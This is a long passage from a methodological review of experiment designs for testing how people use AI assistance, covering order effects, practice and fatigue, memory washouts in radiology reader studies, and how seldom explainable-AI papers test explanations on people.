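The experiments with both designs give little sign that demand effects are the main problem. If survey respondents were trying to confirm the researchers' hypotheses, repeated measurement should produce larger effects, but Jordan and colleagues found smaller ones. Demand effects could still be present but hidden by a stronger wish to be consistent. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* summarizes Clifford and colleagues as saying that researchers can largely dismiss worries about demand, consistency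 and priming. The smaller effects in later experiments suggest that this view was too optimistic, at least about consistency.

Participants in the study by Binns and colleagues are also unlikely to have based their ratings on guesses about what the researchers expected. Those who saw four explanation styles rated case-based explanations lower than sensitivity explanations, but nothing in the procedure indicated which style the researchers expected them to prefer. The interviews suggest that participants had their own reasons. One objected to a case-based explanation because one person's poor performance did not mean another would do badly, but approved of a sensitivity explanation because it offered the applicant alternatives.

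But comparisons of a tool with no tool are more vulnerable to demand effects, because nearly everyone will assume that the researchers hope the tool works. Between-subjects designs don't fully solve this. A participant who reads twenty explanations and then rates their helpfulness can probably guess the purpose without seeing the other condition. Chasseigne, Muñoz Sastre and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing Information Integration Processes Using Between- or Within-Subjects Designs* that many experimental tactics can reduce or eliminate the demand and order effects of within-subjects designs. Researchers could check directly whether guessing matters by telling a random half of the participants what result to expect. If the tool's effect is the same in both halves, guessing probably matters little.

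### Ratings, performance and the question being asked

A participant who guesses the hypothesis can easily add a point to a rating, but cannot choose to judge more answers correctly without knowing which ones are wrong. Accuracy is therefore harder to distort than ratings, although someone who thinks the tool is supposed to help may still work harder while using it. Reliance is easier to distort than accuracy, because a participant who assumes that good subjects follow the AI can accept more of its answers.

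Fewer studies compare the two designs directly on performance. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021), an economics experiment, measured how irrational people's decisions were in an individual condition and a social one. Its main finding held when the analysis included only the condition each person met first. A radiology experiment also used several designs to study how doctors work with AI. The one economics result does not show that performance measures are generally safe from order effects and carryover, and experiments on what people retain after the AI is removed give good reason to expect that they are not. However, the risk for performance comes mostly from learning and dependence, not from comparison between conditions.

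For ratings, the right design depends on whether the people who use the results will compare tools themselves. When a company lets its staff try two critique tools and choose one, the comparison effect is part of what it wants to measure. But it should not use the size of the preference to predict how satisfied staff will be with the chosen tool after a month, when they have stopped thinking about the other one.

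A bank that wants to know how customers will react to a refusal letter should show each person one letter, because most customers will receive only one. As Binns and colleagues point out, someone who applies to several lenders may well see several explanations, and the within-subjects experiment is more realistic for that person. The bank could reasonably run both experiments, but it should not average the results, because they measure reactions in different situations.

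If reviewers have used confidence scores for a year and their employer adds explanations, they will judge the explanations against what they had before. They will not start with explanations and then lose them, so the half of an ordinary crossover that uses that order is irrelevant to them. A better experiment would give everyone confidence scores first and then randomly assign half of them to get explanations as well. The comparison in the second block would be between subjects, but all participants would have used confidence scores first, as the reviewers did.

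Accuracy differs from ratings because an oversight tool is meant to help people catch errors whether or not they have seen an alternative. The employer does not want to measure the effect of seeing both conditions, so any such effect on accuracy is measurement error, even in a study where the same effect on ratings would be informative.

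## Studies in which everyone works alone first and with the AI second

In many studies, every participant works alone first and with the AI second, and researchers estimate the AI's effect from the difference between the two scores. This fixed order is attractive because people give their unaided answers before they have used the tool, so neither learning from it nor depending on it can affect those answers. The order also resembles a second opinion, as when a doctor reads a scan and then looks at what an AI has marked.

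The drawback is that everything else that changes during the session gets mixed in with the tool. In the notation of the crossover model:

expected difference = T + (P2 − P1) + C-none

T is the tool's effect, P2 − P1 is the change due to practice and fatigue, and C-none is whatever carries over from the unaided block. In the earlier worked example, the tool adds 10 points and practice adds 4, so a fixed-order study would estimate the tool's effect at 14. The fixed order avoids a three-point error from differential carryover but introduces this four-point error from practice. In a crossover, the period terms cancel. A fixed-order study yields only two averages, and no analysis of their difference can separate the effect of the tool from that of the session.

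### A new block or a second answer

In some fixed-order studies, people answer one block of questions alone and then another with the AI. In others, they answer a question alone and then revise that answer with the AI's help. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used both forms in *ChatBench*. They recruited 650 crowdworkers to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both language models from 2024. Everyone began with three questions alone. For the next nine, a random half could use the chatbot immediately, while the other half answered each question alone and then again with the chatbot.

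The researchers had people answer alone first because two answers from the same person to the same question give a more precise estimate of what the AI adds. They also used a form without that first answer because they suspected that answering first might change how people used the chatbot, and people outside a study may well go straight to the AI.

Practice and fatigue hardly matter when the two answers are moments apart. However, the person also gets a second look at the question and more time to think. Participants who answered first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Some of them would have changed their minds without the chatbot, but measuring how many requires a group that reconsiders its answers unaided.

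Answering first does not seem to have changed final accuracy much. Averaged over the five sets of questions and the two models, it was about 73% among people who answered first and 71% among those who went straight to the chatbot, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference. Answering first could still have changed how much people relied on the chatbot, even though the averages are similar.

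### Judging the same sixteen cases twice

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* had 26 participants judge a block of cases alone and then judge the same cases again with an AI. Half decided from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

Participants started with five practice cases and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged 16 cases alone, without feedback. Finally, they saw the same 16 in a new order, with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases the explanation showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and for the other eight it showed two similar cases with their true answers. The two explanation types came in random order.

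The researchers wanted an unaided baseline and wanted to know where each person initially disagreed with the AI. They worried that asking people for a decision just before showing them the AI's advice would make them less willing to follow it and would not resemble ordinary use. As a compromise, they put all the unaided judgments in an earlier block.

They also ran a pilot with five people to learn how many decisions people could make in 30 minutes, whether they got tired, and whether the repetition felt unnatural. A pilot this small can show that a session is exhausting, but it cannot measure a modest decline in performance. If each person made 16 judgments, the margin of error on the difference between the first and second halves would be about 20 percentage points.

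In both the pilot and the main study, participants often failed to notice that cases were repeated or could not immediately recall their earlier decisions. The researchers found this reassuring because it made the repetition less unnatural. It also means that participants were partly judging the cases afresh, which makes it harder to measure how often they switch to the AI's answer. Suppose a participant is unsure about a profile and, with no memory of earlier answers, would say "above $50,000" four times out of five. The AI says "above". If the participant happens to say "below" the first time, there is an 80% chance that they will say "above" the second time and appear to rely on the AI, even if they ignore it. This chance variation would not change average accuracy, because it also turns some "above" answers into "below".

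People do change their minds this often on some tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of language-model responses and repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. People would probably repeat their answers more often on the income task, because preferences are probably less stable than factual judgments and people forget more in three days than in half an hour.

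The participants also had to think aloud while they used the AI, but not while they worked alone. The researchers made this choice to save time and avoid fatigue, and they acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made people engage more. A gain over the unaided block could therefore come from the AI, the second look or thinking aloud. When the explanations showed similar cases, people did better than either they or the AI did alone. Feature explanations did not improve on unaided work and increased over-reliance. The comparison between the two explanation types is more reliable than the comparison with unaided work, because both types came with a second look and thinking aloud, and their order varied, although carryover from one type to the other remains possible.

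### Separating people, questions and the AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed the *ChatBench* data to find out who gains most from working with an AI. Its main analysis covers 667 people and 11,008 answers. Every participant gave their first three answers without the AI, so the AI always came second.

Their model uses log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of a right answer, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%:

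log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − β

log-odds of a right answer with the AI = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is a person's ability and β is a question's difficulty when the person works alone. With the AI, the person has a separate ability, κ, and the question's difficulty changes by γ. The person's gain from the AI is κ − θ.

The unaided answers determine θ and β, and the assisted answers then determine κ and γ. The study assigned questions at random, so about five people answered each question alone and 15 others answered it with the AI. Random assignment keeps a run of easy questions in one phase from being mistaken for an effect of the AI. Three unaided answers provide little information about any one person, so the model pulls uncertain individual estimates toward the group average. Riedl and Weidmann convert the gains back into percentage points. For example, a person with θ = 0.2 and κ =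 1.2 would go from 55% to 77% on a question with β = 0, and from 14% to 31% on a harder one with β = 2, if γ is zero for both.

On average, the gain was 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. The model treats a person's gain in log-odds as the same on every question, apart from the adjustment γ. Riedl and Weidmann tested this assumption and found no clear departures from it. The model also assumes that order has no effect, since it has no term for period. This is harder to test because everyone's assisted answers came in the second phase, so κ also includes any effect of practice or fatigue. If tiredness lowered everyone's log-odds by 0.1 in the second phase, the estimated gain would be 0.1 too small.

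To check this, Riedl and Weidmann added 3,056 unaided answers that some participants gave after the first phase. A model with three phases (alone, alone again, and with the AI) can estimate the change between the two unaided phases and subtract it from the AI's effect. In an invented example, people who scored 55% alone, 53% alone again and 75% with the AI would have a simple gain of 20 points and a corrected gain of 22. Riedl and Weidmann found a slight decline between the unaided phases, which they attribute to fatigue. They conclude that the main analysis somewhat underestimated the AI's benefit, but they don't give the decline in percentage points.

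Fatigue is not the only plausible explanation. Riedl and Weidmann describe the extra answers as a second round of solo work before the AI arrived. But according to Chang and colleagues' published instructions, participants who answered first alternated between working alone and using the chatbot, one question at a time. The total of 3,056 answers fits this, since it is about nine each from 340 people, although one of Riedl and Weidmann's appendices mentions only six unaided questions per person. So from the second of the nine questions onward, people gave their "alone again" answers after using the AI and knowing that they would have it again in a moment.

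Participants also had little reason to try hard. The bonus was 10 cents per question, up to $1.30 for 13 questions, so apparently only one of the two answers to a question could earn it. If people saved their effort for the answer with the AI, the decline doesn't measure how tired they were when they used it, and raising the estimated benefit to correct for fatigue would be a mistake. A group that answered nine more questions alone, with no chatbot afterward, would have given a cleaner measure of fatigue.

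This uncertainty does not undermine the main finding, because people are unlikely to improve by 16 to 24 points through practice on three questions without feedback. Order also does not bias the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama, because each person was randomly assigned one of the two models and used it after working alone.

Riedl and Weidmann interpret κ as an individual's ability to work with AI, but it would also be higher for people who warm up slowly and lower for those who tire quickly. Correcting for the average change between phases does not remove these individual differences. The differences are probably modest, since the model's estimates of people's ability in the two unaided phases correlated at 0.82 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 0.98).

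### How much people change during a session

Annotation studies, in which people label many texts or images, give some idea of how large practice and fatigue effects are. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed crowdworkers who each spent five hours or more completing at least 100 tasks. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed labels from 908 people who each judged up to 50 tweets.

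| Task | Measure | Change from start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images (Hata and colleagues) | Accuracy | −1.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers about images (Hata and colleagues) | Accuracy | −0.9 points |
| Checking other workers' answers (Hata and colleagues) | Agreement with the majority | +0.9 points |
| Judging tweets (Beck and colleagues) | Share labeled hate speech | −2.8 points |
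| Judging tweets (Beck and colleagues) | Share labeled offensive | −4.5 points |

The workers in the first study performed steadily, but they could take a break or leave whenever they liked, and those who tired quickly may never have reached 100 tasks. Participants in an experiment usually have to finish to be paid, so their performance may decline more.

Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have labeled fewer tweets as hateful or offensive later on because they were tired or bored. The study had no correct labels to compare with, so people may have become more lenient without becoming less accurate. Each tweet also appeared in the same position for everyone who judged it, so the decline could partly reflect some batches that happened to have more offensive tweets near the start. If people's judgments did drift, the drift would affect a fixed-order study even in a short session. If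 everyone had received an AI tool for the last 25 tweets, the drift alone would have lowered the average share of tweets labeled offensive in that half by about 2.3 points. In a study of AI oversight, a similar drift could make people flag fewer wrong answers in the second block, and the tool would appear to have made them less vigilant.

Smaller studies suggest that people's labels can also change in other ways. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the later batches. The annotators seem to have started labeling with less thought, although one of the three showed only a weak trend, and runs also lengthen when neighboring texts are more alike.

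People's judgments can change over a break between blocks. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying. One annotator's rate for recent papers was flat within each batch, but it rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which the annotator labeled on a different day. If everyone in a study worked unaided on Monday and with the AI on Thursday, such a jump would look like an effect of the tool.

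### The influence of the previous item

Judgments also depend on what people have just seen. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) predicted each judgment from the same worker's previous judgment and a reference score for the current item. If only the current item mattered, including the previous judgment would not improve the prediction.

When workers rated machine translations, their score for one translation slightly influenced their score for the next. Among reliable workers, a previous score one point higher was associated with a current score 0.03 points higher. Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced this gap only to 0.12, because all the workers saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend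 shuffling the items separately for each worker, which turns the bias into noise that averages out.

On two yes-or-no style tasks, the effect was reversed, and workers tended not to repeat their last answer. For reliable workers judging which of two events happened first, the coefficient was −0.567 in log-odds. If they would choose an answer 50% of the time after giving the opposite one, they would choose it only 36% of the time after giving it. People may expect the two answers to alternate more often than they do. Someone who has just marked an AI's answer wrong might likewise be too ready to accept the next one.

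The previous item's influence on a rating can change during a session. Over 100 translations, the coefficient for reliable workers fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale. In a fixed-order study, ratings in the assisted block would therefore depend slightly less on the previous item, even if the tool had no effect.

### When the drift is large enough to matter

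Changes of one to five points are small compared with the gains from a chatbot that can answer the question, but they matter more for simpler forms of help. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalyzed a between-subjects experiment in which people saw an AI's advice but could not chat with it. People with the advice were more accurate than people working alone by 3.5 points on book reviews, 7.4 on beer reviews and 11.1 on logic questions. In a fixed-order study, drift could easily hide or be mistaken for a difference as small as the one between the two agent interfaces that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared.

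The annotation figures are only a rough guide to the drift in oversight studies. Labeling a tweet takes seconds and leaves little to learn, while someone checking an AI's long report may still be learning what to look for after several hours. Feedback also makes practice effects more likely, so it helps to give it only on practice items at the start, as the study with 16 repeated cases did. Fatigue remains a problem even then, and may explain why people without the AI did slightly worse on their second test in the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

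Practice affects people's speed more than their accuracy. Hata and colleagues found that workers became faster with experience while their accuracy barely changed. If everyone uses the tool second, the tool will tend to appear to save time even when it has no effect.

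## Studies of doctors reading scans with and without AI

The standard way to test whether AI helps radiologists is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several doctors (the readers) judge the same scans (the cases) with and without the AI. Every reader and every case appears in both conditions, so a skilled reader or an easy scan cannot favor one of them. The AI in these studies usually marks suspicious spots, so it gives advice rather than helping anyone check advice. But these studies also test each person twice, and radiologists have studied in detail one problem this can cause, which is that readers may remember the cases.

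These studies usually measure sensitivity (the share of lesions or diseased patients that readers find) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they identify as healthy).

### Three forms of the reader study

In the quickest design, readers see the AI's output immediately after reading a scan alone. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018) describes a study by Tchou and colleagues (2010) in which a radiologist read each mammogram and committed to an interpretation and a level of confidence, then saw the computer's marks and could change either. The researchers wanted to know how long consulting the marks took and how often it changed the result. Remembering the first reading is not a problem here, because the radiologist is supposed to combine it with the marks, as in a clinic that uses the software for a second opinion. However, some readers would have corrected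 themselves on a second look even without the marks. This design also can't show whether AI saves time, since the reader always finishes the unaided reading first.

In other studies, everyone completes an unaided round, waits, and then completes a round with the AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images of 48 children with a brittle-bone disease. After an eight-week washout, they judged the same images in a new random order, with the AI's boxes around suspected fractures. Their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, although the AI alone scored 74.8%.

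A true crossover balances the order of reading with and without AI. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, randomly divided 480 prostate scans into groups A and B and gave each of 16 radiologists 15 cases from each group. In the first session, the radiologists had the AI for group A only. Four weeks later, they read the same cases again with the AI for group B only. The radiologists found 59.0% of the cancerous lesions with the AI and 40.1% without it, and cleared 71.7% of the healthy patients with it and 57.7% without it.

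| Form | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | Each case alone, then at once with AI | None |
| Fixed rounds | All cases alone | All cases with AI |
| Crossover with split cases | Group A with AI, group B alone | Group A alone, group B with AI |

Researchers can also vary the order across readers instead of across cases. In *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, which tested software that highlights changes between an old scan and a new one, nine readers began with the software and nine without it, and they switched more than 30 days later. This ordinary AB/BA design needs enough readers to form two comparable groups, but many reader studies have only about six. If six readers each tossed a coin to decide their order, the chance of an even split would be 31%. Splitting the cases avoids this problem because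 every reader works in both conditions in both sessions.

### What a washout leaves in place

A washout is meant to make readers forget the cases. Haygood recalls looking for nodules on chest X-rays under two viewing conditions in a colleague's experiment. On the second viewing, she found two nodules and was about to move on when she recognized the image and remembered that it had three. She kept looking until she found the third. If she had used AI only on the second viewing, finding that nodule would have been counted as a benefit of the AI, even though she found it because she remembered the case.

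A longer wait between sessions makes doctors less likely to remember the scans. But in a study with fixed rounds, every doctor reads with AI second, so any lasting benefit of practice still inflates the AI's measured benefit. A crossover with split cases avoids this problem because doctors read half the scans in each session with AI and half without it.

A longer gap between rounds can make the problem worse, because readers keep learning at work. Two of the seven radiologists in the fracture study were trainees with six months' experience in pediatric radiology, and the second round began four and a half months after the first. If they spent that time in the same specialty, they had about 75% more experience by the time they used the AI.

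Pauling and colleagues' results suggest that something besides the AI changed some of the answers. When radiologists changed their verdict on an image, they moved away from the AI's verdict about a quarter of the time, probably because they had reread the image. They also raised fewer false alarms in the second round and found slightly fewer of the individual fractures (77.1%, down from 79.9%), as would happen if they had become more cautious. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2015), as described by Haygood and Evans, reanalyzed six reader studies and found that in sessions of 60 or 100 cases either sensitivity fell or specificity rose as readers went on. Pauling and colleagues credit the AI with the drop in false alarms, which is plausible because most of the changes agreed with it. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how much of that drop to expect without it.

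Reading times are even more doubtful. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, Ajmera, Onkar and colleagues (2023) had three readers judge 4,476 chest X-rays alone and then, a month later, with AI. Sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 85.1%, and the average time per X-ray fell from 13.4 to 10.6 seconds. But each reader had already judged all the X-rays once before using the AI. The annotation studies found that practice usually affects speed more than accuracy, so some of the time saved may come from practice rather than the AI.

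Researchers can sometimes tell which part of a result practice could explain. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues (2024) tested software that detects aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Three radiologists read the scans without the AI and then, a month later, with it. The AI also moved suspected dissections to the top of the list. Accuracy was about 98% in both rounds. The average time from the start of the session to the diagnosis of each dissection fell from 15.8 minutes to 5.1, and the time per scan fell from 21.2 seconds to 14.2.

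Most of the reduction in waiting time must come from reordering the list. The software correctly flagged 33 dissections and raised no false alarms, so these cases filled the first 33 places, with an average position of 17th. At the old reading speed, readers would have reached the 17th scan after 17 × 21.2 seconds, or about six minutes. Practice cannot explain that part of the reduction, but it could explain much of the seven seconds saved on each scan.

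When readers in a crossover study use AI for only some of the cases in each session, practice is unlikely to explain even the time saved. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 cases. In each session they read one set of cases with AI and the other without, with an average of 45 days between sessions. They took 136.0 seconds per case with AI and 179.4 without it. Because both sessions included both conditions, readers who got faster over time would have done so with and without AI.

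### What a crossover leaves in place

Even when the order is balanced, carryover biases the estimate by half the difference between the carryover from the two conditions. Memory of the cases is one source of carryover. If the AI points out a tumor in the first session, the reader may remember it when reading the same scan alone a month later. A first reading without the AI gives the reader less to remember, because nobody pointed out what the reader missed. The unaided scores therefore benefit more from memory, and the study understates the AI's effect.

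Readers may also learn general lessons from the AI, such as where tumors are easy to miss. If these lessons improve only later unaided readings, a crossover with split cases understates the AI's effect as much as an AB/BA study does. If they improve all later readings equally, the crossover with split cases estimates the effect correctly, because all its readers have used the AI by the second session and both conditions benefit. The AB/BA study still underestimates the effect, because only the group that had the AI first has learned the lessons by the second session, when that group reads without it.

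Splitting the cases also has a disadvantage, because every reader then uses the AI in the first session. In an AB/BA study, half the readers complete their first block before ever using the AI, so the researcher can fall back on a comparison free of carryover. With split cases, unless the unaided ones come first, a quick learner will apply what they learned from the AI to them within the hour, and the estimate of the AI's effect will be too low in both sessions.

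Comparing the AI's effect in the two sessions would at least reveal a large change. Sun and colleagues pooled the sessions, so their published results do not show whether the AI helped less in the second session. They also used tests that treat the two readings of a case as unrelated, which loses some of the precision that rereading was meant to provide.

How researchers introduce an AI can also affect the results, regardless of the order of conditions. Before the first session, Kim and colleagues showed their readers five cases in which the AI was right, partly to build trust in it. Half of the 20 study cases contained at least one false alarm. The three least experienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged spots as certainly normal without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its marks. The crossover makes this a fair comparison of the two conditions. But all nine readers saw the AI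 succeed first, and early successes can make people rely on an AI more, as the cooking-video experiment suggested. Readers who had first seen a few false alarms might have been harder to mislead.

Readers can also drop out during the washout. Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, ran two crossovers with split cases and a one-month washout, one in the United States and one in Japan, each with the equivalent of six readers. Two of the American radiologists became unavailable midway, and two others replaced them. The researchers had the same person do both readings of each case, which kept differences in skill between the original radiologists and their replacements from affecting the comparison.

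### How long readers remember a scan

Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) write in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* that researchers often separate two readings of the same case by at least a month. Several experiments have tested how well radiologists recognize scans they have seen before. In each, half of the scans in the memory test were repeats or later scans of the same patients, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

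| Experiment | Gap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, chest X-rays | None | 65% |
| Evans and colleagues, bone X-rays | None | 72% |
| Ryan and colleagues, chest X-rays | 1–3 days | 67% |
| Fink and colleagues, chest X-rays | About 35 hours (median) | 65% |
| Evans and colleagues, bone X-rays | About 50 days (average) | 50% |

*Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (Evans, Marom and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest evidence for a long washout. Eleven radiologists viewed 72 X-rays of assorted body parts for three seconds each, with instructions to memorize them. They could tell old images from new ones fairly well when tested immediately, but did no better than chance after an average of seven weeks.

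In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) gave 33 readers a surprise memory test. The readers said they remembered half of the patients they had seen before, but also a fifth of those they had not. The task was harder than in an ordinary reader study because the second X-ray of each patient was a follow-up image, not the original.

None of these experiments shows that four weeks is the right gap. Memory was better than chance after one to three days but not after about 50 days, and four weeks falls between the two. Haygood and Evans think three or four weeks is most likely adequate and more than seven is probably unnecessary. They also cite research on ordinary memory suggesting that people do most of their forgetting in the first month.

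The seven-week result may not apply to long, careful readings. The radiologists in the memory experiment had three seconds per image, whereas those in the prostate study spent a median of seven minutes reading and reporting each case without AI. People remember images better when they look at them longer, though readers in an AI study are not trying to memorize them.

Some scans are also much easier to remember than others. Haygood once recognized a patient's forearm X-ray after four years because the tumor had an unusually large blood supply. She has also dictated a second report on the same normal chest X-ray moments after finishing the first, without realizing she had already read it. No single washout period suits both kinds of image, so she and Evans advise researchers to leave out scans with striking features unrelated to the task.

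The evidence on whether recognizing a scan affects the diagnosis is mixed. *Consistency of response and image recognition pulmonary nodules* compared how consistently radiologists interpreted images they did and did not recognize. Recognition was not significantly related to consistency in five of six analyses, and the sixth result was borderline (p = 0.04).

An accidental experiment by Kallergi, which Haygood and Evans recount, suggests the opposite. Two readers interpreted whole-body scans, then interpreted them again with extra high-resolution images. They were supposed to wait between the two readings but did both within two days. They insisted they had not remembered the cases. Kallergi had them repeat the second reading a month later, and the results differed significantly from those of both earlier readings, which had been similar to each other. Memory may have influenced the readers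 without their knowing it. But the delayed reading was also their third look at the cases, so practice or a change in their standards could explain the difference.

Haygood and Evans conclude that balancing the order matters more than leaving a gap between sessions, and that researchers who are short of time can skip the gap. This is good advice for comparing two kinds of image, because a first look at either kind probably helps about equally with the other. It is riskier for studies of AI, because the AI may reveal things in the first session that an unaided reader would have missed. Balancing the order does not cancel this unequal carryover, so a crossover that tests AI on repeated cases still needs a washout period.

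### What published studies do and what the regulator asks for

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 multi-reader studies in which radiologists looked for or classified cancers with and without AI. Each study had between 2 and 18 readers, with a median of 5.5.

| Safeguard against memory of the cases | Studies |
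|---|---|
| No washout; readers revised their answers on the spot | 4 |
| None reported | 4 |
| Randomization | 2 |
| Washout | 24 |

According to the review, the washouts ranged from one week to six months, but its list of studies includes a chest X-ray study in which the second reading came two to six hours after the first. Fifteen of the 24 studies waited about a month.

Zhao and colleagues treat randomization and washouts as alternative ways to deal with rereading. They describe only one study as reversing the conditions, so it is unclear how many of the others gave every reader the AI second. In the review's main result, which combines 23 studies, sensitivity rose from 0.67 to 0.79 with AI and specificity rose from 0.82 to 0.87. If many of those studies used a fixed order, these gains include the effects of anything else that changed between rounds. Practice probably doesn't explain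 the whole 12-point gain in sensitivity among trained radiologists, but it could explain a few points.

*Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) surveyed 110 experiments, most of them without AI, from two leading radiology journals. In 68 of the experiments, readers' memory of the cases could have biased the results. Of these, 30 balanced or randomized the order of conditions or used a similar method, and 11 mixed the conditions in one session. Another 15 showed at least one condition in the same position to every reader, and 12 did not report the order. The median gap between reading sessions was 14 days, half the customary four weeks.

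Haygood and colleagues trace the advice on reducing this risk to Metz, who in 1989 told researchers to balance the order of the conditions and leave as long a gap as possible between readings. They found no significant change over the decades in how researchers ordered the conditions. More than half of the 68 reports left out the order of the conditions, the order of the images or the length of the gap, so readers of those reports could not judge the risk.

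Companies that sell such software in the United States also have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Mallett and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the FDA required multi-reader studies before sale. Its current recommendations for software that helps detect disease on scans are in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which has an appendix on sources of bias in reader studies that use stored scans. The FDA states that the guidance is not binding, so companies don't have to follow any advice in it about the order of readings or the gap between them if they meet the legal requirements another way.

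### Which practices suit tests of explanations

These studies have the same radiologists read each case both with and without AI, which makes sense because readers and suitable cases are scarce. Sun and colleagues needed a biopsy for every patient, and more than a year of follow-up for those without cancer. The Japanese study by Kiraly and colleagues used every available cancer case and still had only 17.

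Researchers who test explanations on crowdworkers usually have plenty of participants and questions, so they can avoid showing anyone the same question twice. For each question, a random half of the participants see an explanation and the rest don't. Each person still works in both conditions, on different questions. Participants therefore don't need a washout period to forget earlier cases.

Although radiologists are scarce, a study can sometimes avoid having them read the same case twice. The 16 readers in the prostate study made 960 readings, two for each of the 480 cases. With the same number of readings, each could have read 60 different cases, 30 of them with the AI, so that one reader judged each case with the AI and another judged it without. Readers would then have had no earlier reading of a case to remember, and the four-week wait would have been unnecessary. The results would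 have been less precise, because differences between the two readers of a case would add noise. Engineers who can check long AI-written programs are also scarce, and either design could be reasonable for studies of them.

Agarwal and colleagues used two designs in a radiology experiment on AI predictions. Some radiologists read different patients' X-rays in each condition, while others read the same X-rays in every condition, with a washout period between sessions. Memory of the cases can affect results only in the second design, so if the two designs gave clearly different estimates of the AI's effect, memory would be one of the first explanations to check.

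Other practices from good reader studies are easy to adopt in any field. Mallett and colleagues describe a study of ten radiologists that randomized the order of the conditions and the order of the patients separately for each reader. Software can do the same for participants who judge an AI's answers. Mixing both conditions in every session, as the prostate and aneurysm studies did, also works for measures of accuracy. It is less suitable for ratings, because people who have just seen an explanation may mark down the next answer for lacking one.

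Researchers studying AI oversight tools should test the customary four-week gap before relying on it. Chest X-rays look much alike, and in a memory test, radiologists got 65% right on X-rays and 85% right on photographs of varied everyday scenes. Questions put to a chatbot may vary as much as the photographs or as little as the X-rays. In the study that repeated 16 personal profiles within a session, participants often didn't notice the repetition. A researcher who has to reuse questions could run a small pilot that mixes old questions with new ones after the planned gap and asks people which ones they have seen.

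Such a pilot would measure only how well participants remember the questions. In the aneurysm study, half of the AI's false alarms were harmless loops in blood vessels. A radiologist who noticed this in the first session would probably still know it 45 days later, even after forgetting every scan.

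## Surveys of how published studies are designed and analysed

Haygood and colleagues checked every paper for whether it balanced the order of conditions, so they could count the radiology experiments that did. Reviewers of explanation studies have mostly recorded other things, such as the type of design and the number of participants. Their counts show in how many studies order effects and carryover could have distorted the results, but estimating how many of those studies took precautions requires figures from other fields.

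### Explanation papers that test nobody

Most papers on explainable AI report no human experiment. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database for explainable AI and similar terms and found 18,254 papers. They then read the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Of these, 128 tested the method on people (0.7% of the 18,254), 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

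The true share is almost certainly higher. The search paired "human" and "user" with words such as "experiment", "test" and "feedback" but not with "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Many abstracts also leave out the experiment. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews experiments on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's classification. Müller went straight to the full texts of Google Scholar results because the abstracts often did not mention a user study. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) found 220 papers with user studies from about ten years, though their criteria did not require a study to test a method of its own.

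Suh and colleagues note that even if the real number of papers testing explanations on people were ten times their count, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues that found a higher share, with one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences testing explanations on users. By any of these figures, most explanation methods have no results from human studies that order effects could distort.

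Some of the tests that do exist are uninformative. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants. Suh and colleagues also saw many evaluations that asked little more than whether an explanation was good, or which of two explanations was better when one was plainly worse, for instance because it contained grammatical errors. People who see both explanations may judge each by comparison with the other, and when one is weak, they can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for.

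### How often participants meet several conditions

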